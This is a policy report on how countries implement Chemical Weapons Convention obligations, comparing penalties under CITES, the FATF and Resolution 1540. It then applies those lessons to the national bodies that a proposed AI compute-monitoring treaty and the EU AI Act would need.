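The two groups ended up almost the same, but this does not prove that the help was useless. Some of the 29 had received advice before the plan, and others received it later, as Namibia did in 2025. The governments that asked for help may have had the weakest legal departments, in which case they would have done worse without it. They may also have been the most eager to legislate, which would make the help look better than it was. A comparison after twenty years also cannot show whether the countries that received help passed their laws sooner.

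Help with drafting was often not enough. Twelve of the 40 parties that received it still had no law on record two decades later, including Jamaica, Kenya and Malawi. The oddest case is Papua New Guinea, which the Secretariat listed in 2005 among the parties it had helped with drafting, but recorded in 2025 as not yet having begun to develop a draft. An earlier text may have been lost or abandoned.

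The Secretariat reached a similar conclusion in its 2005 evaluation, writing that technical help improves implementation only if the government is "fully committed to following through". This is plausible but hard to test if the only evidence of commitment is that a law eventually passed, because any government that fails to pass one can be called uncommitted afterwards.

The OPCW suggested some signs that advisers could look for in advance. A government should first clearly decide to meet its obligations and involve everyone who would have to carry out the law. It should then make a specific request, explain what it hoped to achieve and stay in touch after the visit. If the Secretariat recorded which governments had met these conditions before it helped them, it could later check whether those governments were more likely to legislate.

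### The gains of 2025

The Secretariat moved the Philippines and Samoa into the top category after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their laws, so the increase of two does not necessarily mean that both countries passed new laws.

The Philippines did have a new statute, but Samoa's case is less clear. The OPCW says closer contact with Pacific countries contributed to Samoa's reporting that its status had changed from partial to complete. The contact may have helped Samoa pass a law, or only report one it already had.

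The Marshall Islands adopted its law two months after its visit to The Hague, the kind of result the Influential Visitors Programme is meant to produce. But the programme supports bills that are nearly finished, and many of them would pass without a visit, so a high success rate would be weak evidence that the visits help.

All three countries had also received drafting help under the 2003 plan. If that help contributed to their laws, it took about twenty years in the Philippines and the Marshall Islands. More probably, the early drafts made it easier to pass a law once somebody in the country was ready to push for a vote.

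The Secretariat could measure the effect of its current help better. When more countries qualify for a visit than it can afford to invite, it could choose the first ones by lot and compare their progress with that of the countries still waiting. The regional conferences allow a similar but weaker comparison, because African parties had theirs before parties in Asia and Latin America. But so few parties complete their laws each year that either comparison would take many years to show a result unless the Secretariat also counted earlier steps, such as cabinet approval.

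## Were countries penalised for the gap, and have penalties worked in other regimes?

No party has lost rights under the Convention for failing to pass implementing legislation. The United States proposed penalties for this in 2005, but many other parties objected, and the Conference settled on more reporting and help. It has suspended only Syria's rights, and that was over chemical weapons. Some other international bodies penalise countries for failing to pass required laws. Their experience suggests that a penalty can get a law passed quickly if the country has trade or finance to lose, though the law may change little in practice.

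### The steps before a suspension

Under Article XII(2), the Conference can restrict or suspend a party's rights only if the Council recommends action. Before that, the Council must have asked the party, under Article VIII(36), to fix the problem by a set date.

Losing its vote in The Hague may not matter much to a small state. Only 126 of about 175 parties took part in the November 2005 Conference, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Tenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2005). Some African parties had no permanent diplomats in the city.

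The Convention has one automatic penalty, for unpaid dues. Under Article VIII(8), a party that owes as much as its last two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond its control. No such rule applies to Article VII, so a government can go 28 years without a law against chemical weapons and still keep its vote.

The Conference has applied even the rule on dues leniently. In 2005 it expressed sympathy for Rwanda, which was behind on its payments, and asked the Council to study more flexible ways for parties to settle their debts.

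### What the United States proposed in 2005

The 2003 action plan did not specify which "appropriate measures" the Conference could take against parties that missed the plan's November 2005 target. On 30 June 2005 the American delegation circulated an informal discussion document, or non-paper, suggesting what these could be. Three OPCW officials, Santiago Oñate, Ralf Trapp and Lisa Tabassi, described the document and the debate that followed in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2005).

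The non-paper divided the parties by how far they had got:

| Parties | What they would have to do | What they would face |
|---|---|---|
| No national authority, no draft law before parliament, or no draft measures to meet Article VI | Explain the failure to the Council and set a timetable within 30 days | Penalties at once |
| Draft or incomplete laws | Submit a national plan, and report after 90 and 180 days | The same penalties if not finished in six months |
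| New parties | Name an authority by 1 January 2006 and pass full laws before the Conference that December | The same penalties if they missed these dates |

A penalised party could not have sat on the Council, held office in the Conference or led its regional group. It would have had to report every quarter, and the OPCW would have helped it only with Article VII. This last restriction might have mattered most to many developing countries, because it would have cut them off from the OPCW's other training and cooperation.

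At the end of 2006, the Conference would have considered action under Article XII against parties that were still behind on implementation. It could also have asked the Director-General to send their names to the UN Security Council.

The American ambassador, Javits (2005), defended a firmer approach when the Conference opened. He said in *10 Conference Of States Parties to the OPCW* that the action plan had in effect given parties two years' grace for "widespread noncompliance with fundamental treaty obligations". He wanted more time for governments that were making an effort and stronger measures for those that had not even named an authority. He warned that if the plan lapsed with nothing to follow it, parties would have to consider other ways of ensuring compliance.

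### Why other parties objected

Between 25 and 40 delegations regularly attended the talks that summer and autumn. According to the Harvard Sussex Program, a significant number wanted consequences for parties that missed the target, while a significant number of others wanted to keep offering only help.

Countries disagreed over how serious a missing law was. The African Group acknowledged that some of its members had been late to notify the OPCW of their national authorities, but said the Convention did not prohibit such delays. The group therefore considered the delay "neither of serious gravity" nor a reason to invoke Article XII, in a statement quoted by Guthrie, Hart and Kuhlau in *Chemical and biological warfare developments and arms control*. Some delegations went further and argued that only breaches of Article I, the basic ban on chemical weapons, could go to the United Nations.

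The Convention's text supports only part of this argument. The Council can act on any case of non-compliance, and Article XII(2) does not limit suspension to breaches of Article I. But the Conference has to find "particular gravity" before it refers a case to the United Nations, which would have been hard to show for a small country with no chemical industry. Supporters of referral replied that a gap in national law could threaten international security because terrorists might exploit it.

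Several states also argued that failing to implement the Convention for lack of resources was not a material breach. This defence was reasonable for a country at war, but much less so for one that had never told the OPCW which office was its National Authority.

Others asked why parties should face consequences for passing laws late when those that were late in destroying their chemical weapons faced none. By the end of 2005, the United States had destroyed about 36% of its stockpile and Russia about 4%, according to Guthrie and colleagues. In December 2006, the Conference extended both countries' final deadline from April 2007 to April 2012. Defenders of the American proposal could point out that the Convention has a procedure for extending destruction deadlines but none for Article VII. Even so, the United States was in a weak position to demand penalties for others when it needed five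 more years to meet its own central obligation.

Some delegations feared that punishment would discourage the remaining non-members from joining. They also doubted that the Conference had the power to impose several of the penalties. The Conference could not take away treaty rights by its own decision alone, and the American proposal would have skipped both the formal request to each party and the Council's recommendation.

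A vote on penalties was also unattractive because it would have needed a two-thirds majority, and 115 of the 174 parties, almost two thirds, did not have complete laws. Many governments would have been voting on penalties they might soon face themselves.

### What the Conference decided

The parties reached consensus at the last possible moment, on 11 November 2005. Their decision, the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), gave parties without an authority until May 2006 to name one. Those without implementing laws had until November 2006 to report the steps they had taken.

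The decision contains traces of the American proposal. If a party sent no information, or too little, the Council was to consult it and ask it to "take measures to redress the situation". That wording comes from Article VIII(36), which the decision never cites, and such a request would have been a step towards measures under Article XII. The Secretariat was also to focus its technical help for parties that sent no information on national authorities and legislation, but without limiting their rights to other cooperation, which the United States had wanted to restrict.

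A government could avoid the Council's request by sending an adequate account of its progress, even if it had not passed the law. By August 2007 nearly all the parties without complete laws had supplied this information, so the decision worked well for getting reports. But it put much less pressure on a government that reported every year that its bill was still in preparation.

The Conference again put off any decision on "appropriate measures", this time to its 2006 session. In 2003 the measures were meant to ensure "compliance" with Article VII, but in 2005 the parties replaced that word with "fulfilment", which did not suggest that anyone was in breach. According to the Harvard Sussex Program, delegations had also deliberately written "time frame" instead of "deadline" when they drafted the 2003 plan.

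The same session elected Kenya to the Council for two years from May 2006. Kenya had reported no implementing measures, and the American proposal might have made it ineligible.

The three officials expected parties that stayed silent until November 2006 to enter the Convention's formal compliance procedure. But the Conference extended the follow-up that December, and it led to no suspensions. The United States still worked through the OPCW's plans and offered help to other governments, according to an American compliance report published by Iran Watch.

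Because the parties decided by consensus, Article VII also became part of wider bargaining. At a Council meeting in November 2007, the Algerian representative asked to add Article VI to the agenda, and Iran in turn asked for Article X, which covers help for parties that come under chemical attack (American diplomatic cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*). Another cable describes an October 2007 meeting on the text of the Article VII decision as well attended but unproductive (Scoop).

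### Why Syria lost its rights

The Conference first used its power of suspension in April 2021. OPCW investigators had concluded a year earlier that the Syrian air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to complete measures including declaring the weapons it still had and the sites where it had made or stored those used in the attacks.

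The Council acted under Article VIII(36). It also decided to recommend action under Article XII(2) at the next Conference if Syria did not complete the measures, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. Syria did not complete them, and the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office.

The process took about nine months, so the Convention's procedure can work quickly if enough governments want it to. But there is little sign that the suspension changed the conduct of Bashar al-Assad's government, which never completed the measures. Syria's cooperation improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

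On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Eyon (2026) reports in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, written for Syria's state news agency, that the draft had 66 sponsors, a record for an OPCW decision. Syria's ambassador called it a sign of support for the country's return to the international community. A new government looking for recognition may value a vote at the OPCW far more than Assad's did.

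The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the decision and reported that 42 munitions left from Assad's programme had been destroyed that August. Much of the work remained, including investigations of past attacks.

Syria was also among the 27 parties with no implementing legislation on record in July 2025, but this seems to have played no part in the decisions to remove and later restore its rights. Syria lost them because of its chemical weapons and recovered them as it began to deal with what remained of those weapons.

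### The argument for penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the best-known statement of the enforcement view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states generally comply with treaties and that most do so without much threat of punishment. But they denied that this shows penalties to be unnecessary, because governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A country that promises not to build weapons it never wanted will comply, but we can't infer from its record how it would behave under a more demanding treaty.

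They called the size of the required change the depth of cooperation. A deeper treaty usually gives a government more to gain by breaking it, so the expected penalty has to be larger too. In a simplified form, a government that considers only its own costs will comply if

*p* × *S* ≥ *B*

where *B* is what it saves by not complying, *p* is the chance that others will penalise it, and *S* is what the penalty would cost it. If a government saves 10 units by not acting and has a one-in-five chance of being penalised, the penalty must cost it at least 50.

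For a country with no chemical weapons, the Article VII duty is fairly shallow, since *B* is little more than the effort saved by not passing a law. The theory predicts high compliance with shallow treaties, yet a third of the parties had not reported complete laws by July 2025. The formula can still explain this, because if *p* is zero, even a small *B* is enough reason to wait. It also implies that a modest penalty might be enough, provided that governments believed it would be imposed.

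Chayes and Chayes, who take the managerial view, reply that penalties seldom work this way. Treaties rarely authorise them, and governments rarely use them because they are hard to organise and sour relations with the target. They also tend to fall on weak states and spare strong ones. If a government cannot pass or apply a law, penalising it does not supply the lawyers it needs. Help can reduce *B* by doing some of the work for it.

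Three other regimes have tried to make governments pass domestic laws or set up national offices. They differ mainly in what happens to governments that don't.

### Security Council Resolution 1540: an order with few consequences

Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to have border and export controls. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds even members that have not joined the relevant treaties.

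In the resolution, the Council asked governments to report within six months to a committee of its 15 members. The committee records each country's measures on a long checklist and matches requests for help with offers. It cannot penalise anyone. The Council reserved the right to take further decisions, but it has not imposed sanctions on a country for failing to legislate.

About two thirds of UN members had submitted a first report by April 2006, and 185 of 193 had done so by the committee's review in 2022. But a government can report that it has no law, so these figures don't show how many countries have passed one. A second binding obligation was evidently not enough for Kenya, Tanzania and Jamaica, which have been bound by both the resolution and the Convention since 2004 but had no chemical weapons law on record with the OPCW in July 2025.

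The resolution has also drawn complaints about fairness, because 15 states wrote duties for everyone else and small governments must write long reports on weapons they have never had.

### CITES: no law, no wildlife trade

The 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) imposes a domestic duty much like the one in Article VII. Each party must name a management authority to issue trade permits and a scientific authority to advise it. Each party must also ban trade that breaks the treaty, punish offenders and be able to confiscate what they trade.

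Since 1992 the CITES secretariat has examined national laws against these requirements and put each country in one of three categories. Category 1 laws generally meet all the requirements, Category 2 laws meet some and Category 3 laws generally meet none. If a country makes too little progress after warnings and a deadline, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade with it in CITES-listed species.

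Thailand, which exports large numbers of orchids, has twice changed its law under this pressure. In 1991 the committee recommended suspending its trade in listed species, and Thailand passed a new wildlife law the next year. In July 2014 the committee gave it until March 2015 to control its domestic ivory market or face another suspension, and Thailand passed an ivory act in January 2015. By June 2016, the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC found about 96% less ivory on open sale in Bangkok than at the earlier peak. Some sellers may have moved online, but the law clearly had some effect on shops.

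Overall, though, only a little over half of CITES parties were in Category 1 in 2022, thirty years after the grading began. The OPCW's share of parties with complete laws is higher, at 67%, but the two figures are not comparable because the CITES secretariat analyses the laws themselves, while the OPCW relies largely on what governments tell it.

The threat's effect also depends on how much wildlife a country exports. Somalia, which has little legal wildlife trade to lose, has spent most of the past two decades under a recommended suspension. In other poor countries, a suspension can hurt people who collect or breed animals and plants legally and have no influence over parliament. CITES tries to reduce this unfairness by offering model laws and drafting help before it threatens to suspend trade.

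### The Financial Action Task Force: a list that banks read

The strongest pressure comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is not based on a treaty. The Group of Seven created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has 40 members. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its standards. Among other things, each must criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing and set up a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives reports of suspicious payments.

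Assessors from other countries review each country's system. If the results are poor, the country usually has a year or more to improve before the FATF puts it on its public "grey list" and agrees a plan of action with it. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. After the FATF's October 2025 meeting, the grey list had 20 countries and territories and the black list had three: North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

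The grey list carries no formal sanction, but banks and investors treat it as a warning and may ask more questions, charge more or stop dealing with the country. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. The effect is hard to isolate because countries with weak controls often have other economic problems.

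Several countries that were slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention moved much faster under this pressure:

| Country | Chemical weapons law | Response to the FATF |
|---|---|---|
| The Bahamas | None on record in July 2025, after at least 16 years as a party | Listed in June 2000, passed a set of new laws that year and left the list in June 2001 |
| Iceland | Still partial in July 2025, after 28 years | Grey-listed in October 2019 and removed a year later |
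| Kenya | None on record in July 2025, after 28 years | Amended its money-laundering laws in 2023 and 2025, but was still on the grey list in October 2025 |
| The Philippines | Passed in April 2025, after 28 years | Listed in June 2000 and passed its first money-laundering law on 29 September 2001, a day before the FATF's deadline for countermeasures |

This is the closest available test of whether these countries lacked the capacity to legislate, because each row compares the same country under two kinds of pressure. The Philippine Congress passed a technical and unpopular law on bank accounts when the alternative was costly, while its chemical weapons bill lapsed and then waited for a sponsor. The four countries are not a random sample, and money laundering matters more to their economies than chemical weapons do. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that a lack of drafting skill was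 the main obstacle there.

The Philippine case also shows that a law passed in a hurry can fall short. The 2001 act required banks to report only very large transactions, and the FATF found it inadequate. Congress amended it in March 2003 under another threat of countermeasures, and the country stayed on the list until February 2005.

Laws that existed mainly on paper were common enough that in 2013 the FATF began to grade how well a country's system works as well as what its laws contain. In April 2022 it reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but their grades for results were much lower. Penalties had done more to get laws passed than to bring about investigations and convictions.

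Critics also have a strong case that the system is unfair. Most countries on the list have no seat in the FATF, although members such as Türkiye and South Africa have been listed too. Listing can also harm people who had nothing to do with the failure, such as migrants who send money home and charities that lose their bank accounts. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors. The poorest countries now generally face a listing review only if they pose a significant risk, and they get two years to improve first.

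### How much of this would carry over to the OPCW?

The three regimes fit the enforcement view better than the managerial one on the narrow question of whether a parliament passes a law. Resolution 1540 has the greatest legal force of the three but almost no penalties, and it leaves gaps like those under the CWC. Countries with something to lose have passed laws within months of deadlines set by CITES and the FATF. But both regimes also give countries help and time before penalising them, so these results do not show that penalties would work alone. Somalia's long suspension under CITES supports the managerial point that pressure achieves little where the state barely functions.

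The OPCW could not easily repeat the FATF's results. Banks act on the grey list because a customer in a badly regulated country can expose them to fines and losses. A chemical company faces much less risk if it sells a common solvent to a country without a chemical weapons law, and many of the 63 parties with incomplete or missing laws buy so little that few suppliers would notice. Powerful governments are also constantly concerned about money laundering, while a missing chemical weapons law in a small state attracts attention mainly at the OPCW.

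The Convention uses trade as leverage only against states that have not joined. Its export bans stop applying to a country as soon as it joins, even if it never passes a law to control the chemicals it buys.

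## What would an AI treaty ask of national monitoring bodies, and who could do it?

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty required countries to track AI chips, data centres or training runs (the computing jobs that produce AI models). The most detailed published draft treaty would require tracking all three, but it mostly does not specify which national body would do the work, and few governments have the specialists for it. The European Union has tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its 27 member states had to name authorities for a new AI law by 2 August 2025, and at least 21 missed the deadline.

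### The treaties and talks so far

One binding AI treaty is open for signature, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has a chapter on oversight but does not require anyone to count chips or report training runs. The Council of Europe (2026), which drew it up, calls it the first of its kind and counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe reported that the EU ratified it in May 2026. After Albania signed in June, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

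In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, they want mandatory safety testing, with governments reporting serious incidents to one another. They also want the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. The call is not binding, and a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do at home. Kenya, for example, signed it, but its chemical weapons legislation has stalled for years.

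Neither the United States nor China signed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN his country would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", while China's ambassador called for a consensus-based global framework. The two governments did agree to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents, but The Tribune says it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

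The EU has said it will keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). By 24 November it was looking to a deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What the published proposals would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of an AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make them safe. The United States and China would lead it, and a Coalition Technical Body would do much of what the OPCW's Secretariat does.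 The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. A milder treaty would allow more AI training but would need much of the same information from each country.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires notice and approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It also requires owners to keep any cluster of linked chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) at a site their government has declared.

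| Task | What each party would have to do | National body |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | List the location, type, number and any serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster within 120 days, then update the list at least every 90 days | Not named |
| Transfers | Give 14 days' notice before chips move, at home or abroad, and wait for approval | Not named |
| Notice of training | Report each run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it starts, with its code, data and expected size | Not named |
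| Licensing | Let American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve or refuse these runs | None, because the inspectors decide |
| Access | Accept continuous monitoring of declared clusters, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it | Not named |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them and give them a domestic channel for reports | Not named |
| Banned research | Keep in touch with researchers, penalise violations and contain accidental discoveries | A domestic agency |

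The draft requires an agency only for the last row. Under Article IX, each party must create or empower one, but its listed duties concern research, so a government could set it up without deciding who counts the chips. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find clusters through reporting laws, sales records, interviews and, if necessary, the police, but they do not say which authority would lead.

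The draft is also less explicit about penalties for hiding chips than about penalties for banned research. Article IX calls for new statutes where a country needs them to punish researchers. Articles IV and V oblige parties to stop illegal training and locate every cluster, but do not separately require a penalty for an owner who fails to report one. Many national laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the same weakness. Negotiators could add such a penalty, since Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes.

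Incident reports are central to the leaders' call, but the MIRI draft covers them only narrowly. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, and the research agency must pass on accidental discoveries. Articles IV to XI contain no general duty to report incidents such as an AI system breaking into another company's network.

Papers on verification tend to leave out domestic implementation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, covers self-reporting by states but deliberately excludes domestic regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes to account for all large-scale computing and show that every part of it went to permitted uses. Either a private institution or a government may have to prove this. A government must first get the figures from the companies on its territory,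 a step at which many parties to the Convention have failed.

The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* suggests asking less of most countries. Binding national law would apply where the leading laboratories operate, and international inspectors would monitor only the computing used for the most capable systems. Cross-border incident reporting would still be mandatory.

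As a precedent for binding private companies, Scher and colleagues cite the American statute and Commerce Department rules that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those rules came more than two years after ratification, but the MIRI draft gives a country 120 days to find its clusters, list them and move them into declared sites.

### Following a chip through the chemical chain

Suppose a company owns 200 H100 chips, worth about $6 million at 2025 prices, and rents them out over the internet. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a customer using all 200 would pass the 10<sup>22</sup> notice threshold in about 14 hours and the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about two months. The company's government would have to take much the same steps as it does for a chemical plant, but more often.

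| Step | Chemicals under the Convention | Chips under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports | Production, use and trade over a year | Its chips, each planned transfer and each large training run |
| The country declares | Within 30 days of joining, then yearly | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| The international body compares | Yearly totals from the exporting and importing countries | Individual transfers, before and after they happen |
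| Inspectors check | Visits of one to four days at Schedule 2 and 3 plants | Continuous monitoring |

The first step depends on domestic law in both cases. If the law doesn't require owners to report their chips, an empty register proves as little as a nil declaration from a country with no reporting law.

The comparison should work better for chips than for chemicals. Many chips carry a serial number that officials can match from factory to data centre, whereas one tonne of thiodiglycol looks like any other. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Officials could therefore use a manufacturer's sales records to find an owner who has reported nothing.

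Those records would be less useful for chips sold before the treaty, since each resale makes a chip harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s from outside, partly by their size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A national body would thus matter most for smaller clusters, such as that of the company with 200 chips, because foreign governments are least likely to find them.

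### Where the comparison breaks down

A threshold for chips goes out of date much faster than one for chemicals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If that continued, work that needed 16 H100s at the start would need about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into such methods. A treaty without that ban would have to keep lowering its thresholds until they reached ordinary computers, or accept that its register covered less and less of the risk.

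Each change would also have to take effect in national law. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and the Executive Council could then keep the change in force. Few countries could update their laws that quickly, judging by how slowly parties to the Convention have adopted the 2019 changes to its schedules.

People can also use chips located in another country. Scher and colleagues, discussing banned research, give the example of a company that hires an employee in a second country to run chips in a third. Under the draft, each party must report large training runs by anyone within its jurisdiction. That duty could fall on the country where the company is based, the country where the chips are, or both. Both might report the same run, or each might leave it to the other. Customs can at least record a shipment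 of chemicals when it crosses a border, but a chip can be rented from abroad without being shipped.

AI inspectors would also look for different things than chemical inspectors, who can follow a chemical through a plant and check how much went in and came out. A chip is not used up, and the same one can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. The draft therefore relies on constant monitoring with cameras, power measurements, resident inspectors and repeat runs of declared jobs. Nuclear safeguards are a closer model for this than chemical inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

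Controls built into chips might eventually let inspectors check the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to resist a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since.

Protecting company secrets would be harder than it is at chemical plants. A leaked production figure may help a competitor, but someone who steals a model can get most of what the company spent its money on. To limit this risk, the draft bars inspectors from taking data out of the training site and requires their access to it to be logged. However, the technical body can also demand copies of the model during and after training, and it must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A French or Korean company would in effect be disclosing its work to the governments of its main competitors. Its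 own national body would have to enforce that disclosure while trying to protect the company, a conflict that India's escort officers face in a milder form.

The deadlines would strain a small office. If another party raised a concern, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, while the Convention allows up to ten days for clarification. An authority with one or two staff could miss the 36-hour deadline if the concern arrived at a weekend.

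Few people can judge whether training code is what a company claims it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. If 193 countries each hired five people of that standard, they would need 965, almost a fifth of the companies' total. Most national bodies would not need them, because keeping a register is closer to customs work or auditing than to AI research. But any country that hosts large training runs would need at least a few, and would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

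### Which countries have the chips and the specialists?

AI computing power is far more concentrated than the chemical industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of about 500 machines, and China 15%. These shares are approximate because the data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total. Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Companies have added a great deal of computing capacity since both counts.

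On these figures, two competent national bodies could cover most of the world's AI computing. But the MIRI threshold of 16 chips would reach well beyond the 32 countries, because a university or a bank can own a cluster of that size. Some countries with no declarable chemical plants would probably have chips to declare.

The AI safety and security institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 have many of the specialists a treaty would require but few of the legal powers. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, but it could not compel companies to let it test their models. It tests advanced models with the companies' agreement. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. Neither was set up to keep a national register of chips.

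The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Uuk notes that the European Commission has still faced criticism over the resources and pace of its enforcement.

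Existing trade offices may be a better starting point for the register than the institutes. The U.S. Commerce Department already runs the country's chemical reporting rules and its export controls on AI chips. It has experience requiring companies to report figures and checking where goods went, though its export controls cover only chips that leave the country.

### The EU's deadline of August 2025

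The EU's AI Act is the nearest available test of whether governments set up AI authorities on time. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, so companies have duties under it even where the national parliament has passed no law. But each government must still name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority enforces the rules on AI systems, and a notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify them. One market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, from Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a role much like that of a national authority under the Convention.

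The test differs from an AI treaty in two ways. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, so the national authorities do not have to monitor the largest training runs. But they can examine a company's data sets and source code and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Naming such an authority is therefore harder than notifying the OPCW of a contact office and often takes a statute.

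Most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that tracks the designations, found that nine of the 27 EU members had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Three of those nine finished late, with Italy's law taking effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. So at most six countries (Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Malta) met the deadline in full.

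By November 2026, six EU governments had still not chosen an authority and ten had made only provisional decisions, according to a Politico report summarised in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). That means that fifteen months after the deadline, 11 of the 27 member states (41%) had finished.

As with the Convention, the count depends on who is counting and what they accept:

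- The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight contact points on the Commission's official list in March 2026. The Commission marked three of these as provisional, and its list omitted Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force.
- Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and classed the governance of only about two countries as undefined. He counted Austria and Belgium among those with a central authority, though the Future of Life Institute reported that neither had formally appointed one.
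- The Future of Life Institute lists Hungary as finished, on the strength of a 2025 government decree, while the Politico report places it among the six that had chosen nobody.

The stricter counts are the better guide to enforcement, because a body that a government merely expects to appoint cannot yet fine anyone.

The same Act required governments to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection offices and ombudsmen, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. Most of those bodies already existed, so a government only had to identify them, while for the new enforcement role it usually had to decide on powers. Similarly, more of the Convention's parties have named an authority than have passed the laws it needs.

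### Why rich governments with a clear deadline were late

Few of these governments can plausibly blame a lack of lawyers or money. They also could not have misunderstood the duty, because Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, sent them practical guidance before the deadline on what to submit, including a full list of authorities and the name of the contact point.

Governments have left little public explanation of the delays, but the Future of Life Institute's notes show how far each had got by June 2026:

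| Country | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Belgium | The 2025 coalition agreement names the expected authority, but the government has not appointed it |
| Germany | The cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026, and both houses still have to pass it |
| Greece | The government expects to produce a draft that month |
| Luxembourg | A bill has been pending since December 2024 |
| Netherlands | The government published a draft in April 2026, eight months after the deadline |
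| Poland | The lower house passed a bill on 11 June 2026, and the upper house comes next |

Some of these governments had already chosen an authority and were waiting for parliament, while others hadn't finished drafting the law. The Act lets each country divide the work as it likes, and about two thirds of the countries Cabas Arráiz mapped have spread it across several existing regulators. The Dutch draft involves ten bodies and a Latvian plan involves 12 to 14. Each body has to accept its share, which probably slows things down, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland divided the work among 15 bodies and still finished well before most others. It used a statutory instrument, a regulation that a minister can make without a new act of parliament.

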